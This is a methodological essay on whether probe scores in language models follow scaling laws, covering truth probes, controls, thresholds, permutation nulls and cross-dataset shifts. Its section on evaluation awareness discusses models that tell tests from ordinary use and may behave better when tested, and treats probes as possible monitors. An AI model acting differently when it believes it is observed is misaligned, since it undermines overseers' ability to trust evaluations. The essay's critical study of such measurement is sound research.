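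Under a threshold law, a model that passes easily tells us no more than one that barely passes. A curve law commits itself to a number for each model. Wu and Wei state theirs in terms of probe error, $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$. With $N$ for the number of parameters in billions, they fit

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

For truth in Qwen2.5, with CC++ and a million labels, $A$ is 0.147 and $\alpha$ is 0.216. Each doubling of size then multiplies the error by 0.86, and all seven models fall within 0.012 of the curve. The curve reaches an error of 0.2 at about 240 million parameters, so for this family and probe, the truth-probe law could have used a minimum model size a quarter as large.

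An ordering law claims only that one thing ranks above another, such as that the larger of two models in a family always has the higher AUROC. It needs no constants, but it can more easily hold by chance. If size made no difference, a family with two sizes would be in the right order half the time, and a family with three sizes one time in six. A small deviation can also refute a strict ordering law. In one of the six pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, the larger model has a slightly higher error, which refutes the strict ordering law even though all seven models stay close to the curve.

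A curve law can also avoid failure if its constants are allowed to vary. Wu and Wei conclude that their curve holds in all five families they studied, with different constants in each. The exponent runs from 0.104 in Ministral-3 to 0.405 in Qwen3.5, so doubling the size removes 7% of the error in the first family and 24% in the second. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, and a curve with two free constants passes exactly through any two points, so OLMo-3 could have contradicted the law only by sloping the wrong way. Wu and Wei therefore claim only a shape for all families, and it predicts nothing about a new family until someone has measured several of its models.

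Their second law adds the number of labels, $D$, and one more constant, $B$:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

Under this formula, the error is 0.5 (chance) with no labels and falls towards the floor $E(N)$ as labels accumulate. On one of the six tasks, recognising harmful requests, the formula is off by as much as 0.122. Letting one more constant vary cuts the typical miss on that task from 0.040 to 0.012, which suggests that the formula has the wrong shape there. Wu and Wei conclude that the formula holds on every task, though less closely on some. The simpler formula may still be the better planning tool, but they don't say how large a miss would have led them to reject it.

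### Evaluation awareness as a power law

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (September 2025), by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, leaves much more open. It reports that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, follows "a clear power-law scaling" with model size. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than afterwards. The paper presents the law as a way to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger, future models.

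The team started from 203 synthetic entries that contrast testing with deployment, such as the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" with the answers yes and no. For each layer, they computed a probe direction by subtracting the average activation for deployment from the average for testing. They then took 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, an existing benchmark that labels each prompt as a test or as ordinary use. They projected each prompt's activations onto the direction, averaged over its tokens, and calculated the AUROC. A model's score is the largest value of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ across its layers.

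The paper reports 15 models from four families but lists only ten in those families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Llama 3.1, two of Phi-3, and GPT-OSS-20B. The team also measured several sizes of Qwen2.5 but excluded them from the main analysis, and these may be the other five. If so, the trend is based on ten models, and only Gemma has enough sizes to show a curve within one family.

A power law has the form $y = aN^b$. The text gives no value for $a$ or $b$, no margin of error and no measure of fit. The evidence is a scatter plot with a "smoothed trend line". Nobody can calculate from this what a model with 400 billion parameters should score, so no score from such a model could contradict the power law. Others can test only the ordering law inside it, that larger models score higher.

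The measuring procedure also left a choice open. The team ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the fixed text and markers placed around a user's message. They reported the score from the default template, which was substantially higher than the other two. That choice is reasonable, but a complete statement would have specified which template to use for every model in advance.

### What is wrong with the score

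Even with an exponent, the law would fail for large enough models. AUROC never exceeds 1, so the score never exceeds 0.5, but a rising power law eventually passes any limit. Suppose the score were $0.2 \cdot N^{0.15}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters. At 70 billion parameters, the score would be 0.38, an AUROC of 0.88. It would reach 0.5 near 450 billion, and at a trillion the predicted AUROC would be 1.06. The curve has to bend before the score passes 0.5, and the team wanted to use the law for larger models.

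The problem disappears if the law describes the error that remains, as Wu and Wei's does, because a falling power law approaches zero without crossing it. Their law fails for very small models instead. For truth in Qwen2.5, it predicts an error worse than chance below about 3.5 million parameters. Nobody needs a safety probe for so small a model, so restricting the law to larger models doesn't make it less useful.

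The absolute value creates a different problem, because AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 both score 0.3. An AUROC of 0.2 means that a direction built to point towards tests ranks ordinary prompts above test prompts four times out of five. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same method on other models and gives a reason for disregarding the sign. The method builds the direction from activations at a single answer token but applies it to activations averaged over the whole prompt, so which group of prompts ranks higher has no clear meaning.

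This defence is fair if the claim is only that the two kinds of prompt differ along the direction, but not if the claim is that the direction represents being tested. Anyone who wants to use the probe as a detector also has to know, before seeing the labels, whether a high score indicates a test.

Choosing the best layer also favours larger models, because they usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score. Qwen2.5 has 24 layers at 0.5B and 80 at 72B. Suppose no layer carried any information and the layers varied independently. With 200 prompts of each kind, each layer's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.029 by chance. The best of 24 layers would typically be 0.063 away from 0.5, and the best of 80 would be 0.076 away.

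Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference from this source is probably smaller, and it could not produce a large trend by itself. But it has the same sign as the trend the team reported. Directions that happen to pick up something irrelevant, such as prompt length, would add to the difference. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search would show how high the best layer would score by chance.

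### The family that did not fit

Chaudhary and colleagues state that they excluded Qwen, and they show its results in an appendix, where the scores of the Qwen models do not rise with size. In the abstract of a forum version of the paper, the team had still planned to examine "the Qwen and LLaMA families", so Qwen was part of the intended scope.

The team excluded Qwen because it showed anomalous patterns across its layers, which they connected with reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark questions. A model that has memorised the test prompts would be a poor test of the law, but the rule should then be to exclude any model that shows signs of having memorised these 400 prompts. The team didn't check for such signs in Qwen or any other family.

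The researchers also applied their reason for removing the Qwen family inconsistently. The best layer was layer 2 in Qwen2.5-32B and layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B, and the paper suggests that the same cause may explain both. Gemma-3-27B also departed from its own family's trend, but the researchers kept it in the analysis as an outlier, while they removed the whole Qwen family. If a team can remove a family partly because its scores look wrong, the claim that a law "holds across model families" means only that it holds in the families the team kept.

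### Eleven more models

Manek published his test in June 2026. He tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, using the same 203 entries to build the directions and the same 400 prompts to score them. The depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the input to 1 at the last layer.

| Model | Highest AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 |
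| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 |

In Qwen2.5 the score rises, falls and partly recovers. In Gemma 2 it falls at every step. One of the smallest models has the highest score overall. Manek concludes that the data do not support a universal power law.

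Some of these differences are too small to mean much. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.024, so the order of Qwen2.5 14B and 32B could be due to chance. Chance is a harder explanation to accept for the drop from 0.792 to 0.690 between Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, or for Gemma's drop from 0.756 to 0.586.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. He gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its continuation with the rest of the question. The overlap was low for every model, between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen's scores were similar to the others'. He then compared how well each model predicted these prompts with how well it predicted similar ones from another part of the dataset. The benchmark prompts were less predictable for all eleven models, whereas memorisation would have made them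 more predictable. The two sets of prompts overlap somewhat, and neither check can detect a more general familiarity with writing about AI tests, but the checks do remove the most specific reason for leaving Qwen out.

Manek's study isn't an exact repetition, because it includes Gemma 2 instead of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 instead of Llama 3.1, and nothing above 32 billion parameters. It also records each model's highest AUROC, whereas the original recorded the greatest distance from 0.5, so a layer with a strongly reversed ranking would raise a model's score only in the original. The 2025 result could therefore still stand as a description of the ten models it covered. But Chaudhary and colleagues claimed a law that holds "across different model families" and extends to future ones. Gemma 2 is within that scope, and its scores move in the opposite direction to the one the law predicts. Eleven models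 can't settle whether a law holds on average over families, but Chaudhary and colleagues don't state theirs as an average.

In both studies, the score may not measure what its name implies. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer, and Manek takes his readings before a layer's attention has acted. If his numbering is as he describes it, the best reading in this model comes from the token embeddings, before any information has moved between tokens. The direction there could reflect only which answer tokens, such as "A" or "B", were more common on each side, so a prompt's score would be a kind of weighted word count.

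Manek suggests that large models may represent the test setting more abstractly and earlier. An AUROC of 0.754 obtained from embeddings can't support that, because at that point the network has not begun to process the prompt. So his results refute a law about this score but leave open whether awareness of being tested, if measured better, grows with model size.

### Guide Labs' curves

Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with interpretability built in, avoided the most basic of these faults. The headline claim of Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) is that interpretability follows an empirical law, and the company gives the function:

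$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of interpretability, $C$ is the computation used in training, and $e$ is the value the measure approaches as $C$ grows. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise. Because the second term shrinks towards zero, the curve flattens out at $e$ and doesn't go past the measure's natural limit.

The measures concern a special module between the transformer and its output. It expresses each internal state as a sum of human-labelled concepts, further concepts that the model finds during training, and a remainder. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), defines four measures:

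- concept loss, the error in detecting labelled concepts
- independence loss, the overlap between labelled and discovered concepts
- concept contribution, the share of a prediction that passes through concepts
- concept alignment, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well a concept's favoured words fit its label

The researchers fitted the curves to small models and used those curves to predict the values for Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and training tokens.

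| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

These predictions could have failed, and the one for the independence loss did. Guide Labs describes that loss as better than predicted, which is true of the curve based on compute. But the loss is much worse than predicted under the version based on parameters and tokens, which the company presents as the finer law. A law that predicts a number fails when the number is wrong in either direction, even if the result is better than predicted.

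The finer version also fitted the small models better. For the family that includes Steerling-8B, it explained 88% to 94% of the variation in each measure, compared with 50% to 75% for compute alone. But its predictions of independence loss and alignment were further off than those from compute alone. A formula with more constants can fit the quirks of the models used to set them, so a close fit to those models is weak evidence about how well it will predict the next one.

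Tolerance also matters. According to the technical report, the predicted concept loss is within 0.0004 of the measured value. Since the measured value is only about 0.002, the error could be as large as a fifth of it.

For several measures, the data could not determine $e$. The 90% interval for the final independence loss in Steerling's family runs from 0 to about 3.7, so the curve might already be close to its plateau or might have a long way to fall. This loss rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's training. The researchers attribute the rise to how they changed the training conditions over time, an effect they had not seen in small trials. The law's scope would therefore have to include the training schedule.

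The scope is narrow because all the models come from one company, share a library of more than 33,000 concepts and use the same training recipe. The four measures can't be calculated for Llama or Qwen because those models lack the required module. A law limited to one recipe is still a candidate law, and Guide Labs attributes its results to the recipe. But the title of its post is about interpretability in general, which the curves don't measure.

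### What a power-law fit has to beat

Researchers often support a power law by showing that the data form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but other curves look much the same over a limited range. In Qwen2.5, the CC++ error on truth falls from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. A power law fits both points, and so does a curve on which each doubling of size subtracts the same amount from the error. At about six billion parameters, halfway between the points on the logarithmic scale, the power law predicts an error of 0.100 and the other curve predicts 0.118. At 700 billion, the power law predicts 0.033 and the other curve predicts zero error for the probe. A power-law fit therefore needs to be compared with named alternatives on the same data, over a range wide enough to tell them apart.

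Wu and Wei compared six functions for the effect of adding labels, using the 70 truth measurements from Qwen2.5. The one they chose has a typical error of 0.017, compared with 0.028 for the next best function with equally few constants. A more flexible function reduced the error to 0.013, but it needs one more constant for each model.

They also measured how much the exponent depends on which model sizes are included. Fits to two neighbouring sizes of Qwen2.5 gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57. With three sizes the range was 0.10 to 0.28, and with four it was 0.17 to 0.25, close to the 0.216 from all seven. The exponent settled once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Ministral-3 spans a factor of only 3.6 and OLMo-3 a factor of 4.4, so their exponents are still uncertain. All these exponents come from fitting, and deriving them from the network's design, for example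 from its width, would leave less freedom to adjust them.

Predicting the error of a model outside the fit is a harder test, provided that the prediction is compared with a serious alternative. Wu and Wei fitted their curve to the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. A straight line of error against the logarithm of size, drawn through the two largest models in the fit, was that close in 54% of cases.

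The most important baseline for a candidate law to beat is the assumption of no change, which predicts that a larger model will have the same error as the largest model already measured. This baseline does well at nearby sizes because models of similar size tend to have similar errors. When Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict the 7B model, the power law and the no-change baseline each came within 0.02 in 7 of 11 combinations of probe and task. At 72B, the power law was within 0.02 in 8 of the 11, and the baseline in only 2. The case for a curve law therefore rests far more on distant predictions than on near ones.

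Only three of the five families had enough sizes to predict the next model: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The two Qwen families come from the same developer.

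## Whether the same score means the same thing in different models

The truth-probe law uses an AUROC threshold of 0.8 for every model, which makes sense only if that score means the same thing in each one. Results from two of the 14 models in Vicidomini's study suggest that it may not. TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B share an architecture and are almost the same size, and a linear probe for truth reaches 0.831 in both. But when he scores the same sentences along one fixed direction in each model, the AUROC is 0.748 in TinyLlama and 0.690 in Llama. More of the probe's score depends on information outside that direction in Llama than in TinyLlama.

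### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe with many adjustable weights can reach a high score partly by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much memorising contributes. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, an older language model, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its label.

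Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned most of the real labels by memorizing a label for each word.

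The same problem affects comparisons between representations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because words are easier to identify from the first. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a different correction, one minus the ratio of the error on the real task to the error on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's figures give 0.90 for both layers. How the layers compare therefore depends on the choice of correction, and the same is true of two models.

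*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best solution to one is a lookup table, so the task hardly resembles natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, and finds that control accuracy drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation too, and two models may differ in selectivity because words are easier to identify in one of them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that even random features carry a lot of decodable information, which is a reason to run every probe on an untrained copy of the network as well.

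Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in training and in the test. With truth probes, if each statement appears only once, a probe trained on random labels learns nothing it can use on new statements, so the control score is close to 0.5 in every model. The control score averages 0.488 in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. Subtracting the same 0.5 from every model's AUROC can't make the scores more comparable.

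A useful control has to keep some irrelevant cue that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that keeps position in the reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning leads to success, which depends partly on how far the reasoning has progressed. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so a probe can do well only by learning each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

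### An axis from pairs of sentences

Vicidomini reduces what the measuring tool can learn much further, by using a direction that needs no training. He starts from minimal pairs, which differ in one content word that makes one sentence true and the other false. For each pair $i$, he subtracts one activation vector from the other:

$$d_i = h_i^{\text{true}} - h_i^{\text{false}}$$

The subtraction removes most of what the two sentences share, such as their topic. He stacks the differences $d_i$ as the rows of a matrix $D$ and applies a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. The first direction, $v_1$, is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2$. He calls $v_1$ the axis and defines a sentence's score as $v_1 \cdot h$.

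Swapping the true and false labels within a pair would only reverse the sign of $d_i$, and squaring removes the sign. The labels within pairs therefore don't affect the axis, only which end of it stands for "true", which he determines on the training folds. The method still needs someone who knows the facts to write the pairs.

On 45 pairs about common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, the axis reaches 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is the best score from 29 layers, counting the embeddings, so part of it could be luck. In each of 200 test runs, Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within pairs and repeated the whole analysis, including the search over layers. The scores from these runs have a mean of 0.588 and a 95th percentile of 0.664. The mean is above 0.5 because each run keeps its best layer. No shuffled run reached 0.938, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest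 that 200 shuffles can give.

The axis scores 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of more obscure facts, and 0.638 on a mixture of two datasets. Both scores have the same p-value, so the p-value doesn't indicate how strong the signal is. A score of 0.638 beats every shuffled run with 250 pairs, but it would have been below the null's 95th percentile on the 45 common facts. A fixed threshold such as 0.6 can therefore be well above chance on one dataset and within the range of chance on another.

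Comparison with the shuffled runs rules out chance but not surface cues. If the true sentences used different words from the false ones, a direction that tracked wording would beat the shuffled runs just as easily as one that tracked truth.

### The effect of one full stop

Vicidomini ends every sentence with a full stop and records the activations at that token. The last token is then the same in both sentences of a pair, so any difference between the two vectors must come from earlier tokens through attention. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer, "star" or "planet", and the difference between the vectors includes the difference between the two words.

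He measured six models with and without the full stop. With it, the AUROC at the embeddings is exactly 0.5, as it should be before any layer has processed the sentence. Without it, the average is 0.534. The full stop has a larger effect on the gap between the linear probe and the single axis, which averages 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it. In one model, the gap disappears when the full stop is removed.

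A researcher who left out the full stop could have reported that truth lies almost entirely along one direction in all six models. Vicidomini attributes this apparent regularity to the identity of the answer word. Because the researcher would have left out the full stop in every model, adding more models would only have made the regularity look better supported.

A second pattern in his study had a similar cause. In 13 of the 14 models, the MLP pushed activations towards the true end of the axis at the layer where truth was most readable, and towards the false end one layer later. But he had fitted the axis to activations that already included that layer's MLP output, so the MLP had helped set the direction he measured it against. When he fitted the axis at other layers, the reversal moved with it, and when he left the MLP output out of the fit, the push towards "true" generally became a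 push towards "false".

### Testing the law on 14 models

The table gives results for all 14 models on the 250 CounterFact pairs. The second column shows how many of 200 CounterFact facts each model completes correctly when it simply continues the text.

| Model | Facts completed (of 200) | Single axis | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
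| Qwen2.5-3B | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63 | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72 | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66 | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71 | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 62 | 0.748 | 0.831 |
| Phi-2 | 75 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Granite-1B-A400M | 52 | 0.662 | 0.806 |
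| Granite-3B-A800M | 68 | 0.682 | 0.832 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the linear probe passes in 11 of the 14 models and the single axis passes in 3. The linear probe fails in Qwen2.5-0.5B, OLMo-2-1B and Phi-2. Qwen2.5-0.5B is too small for the truth-probe law to cover, but the other two have more than a billion parameters, so their failures count against the law. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of one AUROC at about 0.022. Phi-2's 0.759 is therefore about two standard errors below the threshold, and Granite-1B's pass at 0.806 could easily have been a failure. OLMo-2-1B's 0.644 is far too low for sampling error to explain.

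At a threshold of 0.6, both methods pass in all 14 models. The same table could therefore be used to claim that the law holds in every model or that it fails in most of them, depending on the threshold and the method.

For any set of scores, a threshold just below the lowest one will produce a law with no exceptions so far. The lowest score here is 0.616. If someone chose 0.6 after seeing the table, none of the 14 models could have failed, so only new models could test the law. Even if the next model were drawn at random from the same population as these 14, it would have a 1 in 15 chance of scoring lower than all of them, and models from unfamiliar families could do worse.

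A threshold needs a justification that doesn't depend on the scores it will be applied to. It could be set at the upper end of the scores obtained with shuffled labels (a permutation null), or at the score where a monitor would make few enough mistakes to be useful. Neither method would support a threshold of 0.6, because shuffled labels averaged almost 0.6 on the 45 common facts, and a monitor scoring 0.6 would rank a false statement above a true one 40% of the time.

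### What each model knows

A probe for truth can find only what the model has learned. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe scores 0.989 on the common facts and 0.854 on CounterFact, where the model correctly completes about a third of the facts. The weights and the method are the same, so the drop comes from the material. A low score in another model could mean either that truth is hard to read from that model or that it never learned these facts.

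Counting the facts each model completes helps only partly. OLMo-2-1B completes 66 facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B completes 64, yet their probe scores differ by 0.21. Vicidomini warns against comparing these counts between model families, because a model may know a fact but continue the sentence differently, and families differ in how they tend to continue sentences.

In an earlier version, he claimed that the gap between probe and axis "tracks knowledge every time", with a smaller gap in models that complete more facts. When he measured again, he found that he had compared Qwen2.5-1.5B's gap on the mixed dataset (0.203) with the other models' gaps on CounterFact alone, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's gap is 0.062. He replaced the claim with a weaker one, that the gap shrinks with knowledge within each family, but its overall level differs between families.

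The corrected table doesn't fully support the weaker claim either. Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-trained version complete 71 and 69 facts, but their gaps are 0.098 and 0.007. The number of known facts doesn't explain the smaller gap, which is presumably due to the extra training. In the Granite family, the model that completes more facts has a slightly larger gap, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

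Vicidomini also reports two failed predictions that he had recorded before the runs. He had fitted a separate axis for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as mother tongue or manufacturer, and found that the angles between these axes are similar across models. One prediction was that this similarity came from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger teacher model, as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 did. If so, models trained without a teacher should agree less with the rest. But TinyLlama and OLMo-2-1B, which had no teacher, ranked fifth and seventh of the 14 models for agreement with the others, above Gemma-2-2B and both Llama 3.2 models.

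The other prediction was that the balance between attention and MLP after the most readable layer depends on the number of parameters, as it had seemed to in four models. Across ten models, the balance did not consistently rise or fall with parameter count. He adds that 250 pairs are too few to settle the question either way.

Two more of his recorded predictions failed. Both concerned what he calls an "Empirical Law", that attention increases the difference between true and false along an existing axis and the MLP reduces it. He expected Phi-2 to be an exception because its attention and MLP parts work side by side instead of in sequence, but it followed the law. He expected the two Granite models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, to follow the law, but in the larger one the MLP increased the difference at the most readable layer. He now states the law for "the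 dense models studied", meaning those without such routing, so it covers only models he has already measured and gives no prediction for new ones.

### High scores from random directions

A permutation null tests whether the scores along a chosen direction are related to the labels, but not whether other directions would do just as well. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) describes a probe for which this distinction mattered a great deal.

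Yen asked Qwen2.5-7B to split short biographies into separate claims. Each biography contained a year that Yen had changed, and the instructions allowed the model to correct mistakes. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62. Yen then tested whether a probe trained on a different kind of conflict, question answering in which a passage contradicts what the model has learned, could separate the two groups of claims. If it could, both kinds of conflict might involve the same mechanism. The probe's AUROC reached 0.98 at the last layer, and a permutation test over all the layers gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible for that test.

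Yen next scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions. At the last layer, the middle 95% of their AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. At most layers, the trained probe's score fell within the range of scores from the random directions. This can happen when two small groups differ strongly in many respects at once, because almost any direction then captures some of the difference. A new probe trained on the claims themselves reached at least 0.96 on every comparison, including one that separated only two versions of the biographies.

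After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at the last layer. When Yen drew random directions that vary in the same way as the activations of the claims, the probe didn't beat them at any layer. The result at the last layer may still be real, since the probe scored much lower when it had to separate copied from recalled details without any conflict. But the probe failed the standard Yen had set beforehand, which was to beat random directions in at least half of the layers.

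Changing only the layer moves the score of Yen's probe from 0.98 at layer 28 to 0.53 at layer 22. An earlier version of the study had reported a threshold law, a minimum model size for the transfer to work, based on a single selected layer in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Yen withdrew it because the layer comparison showed that one layer is not a reliable basis. In Mistral-7B, the original code inserted the start-of-text marker twice, and the probe stayed near chance at 0.534. Correcting the code changed the score, so an apparent difference between Qwen and Mistral was partly due to a formatting error.

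A random-direction control needs to include the spread of its scores, because their average is expected to be 0.5 on any data. If one direction has an AUROC of 0.7, the opposite direction has 0.3. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses a random probe to argue that its own probes pick up something specific to evaluation. The strength of that argument depends on how rarely a random direction, at its best layer, scores as well as those probes.

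In that study, all six models exceed 0.7 at their best layer, but at different stages of processing. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the last-token AUROC is about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then stays around chance. A signal that appears this early and then fades could easily come from the format of the prompts. Averaging over all tokens also separates the prompts in the model's middle layers, so there is some later signal. The summary "above 0.7 in six of six models" is true of Nemotron, but it omits that the model's last-token score comes from a stage at which it had barely processed the prompt.

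### Floors and ceilings

In October 2026, Garg proposed a way to account for surface cues and difficulty. The proposal uses $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction explains. The floor, $F$, is what a stated set of simple inputs can already predict. The ceiling, $C$, is what the full input can predict at best. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

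$$U = \frac{P - F}{C - F}$$

$P$ stands for the probe's own $R^2$. Garg's example is scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The probe predicts how precisely a gene's activity can be estimated, which depends partly on sequencing depth, or how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. In one dataset the probe scores 0.81 and sequencing depth alone gives 0.60, so the probe recovers 57% of the headroom. In another the probe scores 0.57 and depth alone gives 0.13, so it recovers 52%. The raw scores differ widely between the datasets, but the normalised ones are nearly equal.

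The ceiling can matter as much as the floor. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and then gave them noisier data. With the noisier data, a probe for one of the quantities the models needed recovered a slightly larger share, 82% rather than 78%. Its score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest damage to the representation, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47.

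Garg also calculated floors for published truth probes, using accuracy instead of $R^2$ and short strings of characters and words as the simple inputs. These strings alone reach 0.97 to 0.99 on statements about which of two numbers is larger, so a high probe score on those statements shows very little. The floor drops to 0.49 for probes trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, because the wording no longer helps. The probes still reach 0.97, which is 94% of the headroom if the ceiling is 1.

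This normalisation makes scores from different datasets easier to compare, but it helps much less with comparing models, because the floor and ceiling depend on the data. If two models are tested on the same dataset, the same formula adjusts both scores and their order doesn't change. The ceiling also doesn't depend on what a model knows. For a clearly true or false statement it is 1, even if the model never learned the fact. The truth-probe law could still use the formula to replace its fixed 0.8 with a share of the headroom between floor and ceiling, so that a model couldn't pass just because the wording of a dataset reveals the answers. The law would need a separate check that the model knows the facts.

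Garg recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at the probe's score. Otherwise the researcher can raise or lower the floor to suit the conclusion, as they can with a threshold.

### New wording, new topics, new datasets

A probe's score on one dataset is also a poor guide to its score on another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, published in September 2026, separates three kinds of change. The team took 500 questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and casual internet language. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

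The AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 on the other three styles, with the same held-out facts. It fell by 0.031 on medical specialties absent from training, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam datasets, MMLU-medical and MedMCQA. Question format doesn't explain the largest drop. When the team rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA and left the answers alone, the score went from 0.561 to 0.559. They suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they reached this by eliminating other causes and haven't tested it.

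For a cross-model law, it matters that the drops differ between models. Averaging the three other styles gives these results:

| Model | Textbook style | Average of other styles | Patients' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.683 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.680 |

In textbook style, the score rises with every step in size, as an ordering law would predict. In the other styles, Qwen2.5-7B does no better than Gemma-2-2B, which has less than a third of its parameters. In the last column, which uses 84 questions the public had posted online, the two larger models are well ahead again, but Qwen has the highest score. The intervals around these scores are wide, about 0.06 on either side for the textbook column, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain throughout. Llama-3-8B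 is the only model to pass 0.8, by 0.002, and on MedMCQA the same probe scores about 0.60.

The average loss from a change of style also depended on how the team selected the layer, ranging from 0.080 to 0.160. For one model, the best cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", which AUROC ignores, varied from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles.

Training the probe on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles, so part of the loss came from the narrow training data. A probe may therefore fail on new data because of its training set, even if the information is present in the model. Anyone proposing a law has to specify whether they mean that the information is present, which can be tested by training a new probe on the new data, or that the same direction still works, which can be tested by applying the old probe.

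### What to report with a cross-model score

If a paper compares probe scores between models, readers need enough detail to rule out the alternatives above:

- The exact text each model received, including the final character, any chat template and any special markers, with the token position and the AUROC at the embeddings.
- The number of training and test items, how the researchers kept related items together when splitting them, and how many of the facts each model can produce.
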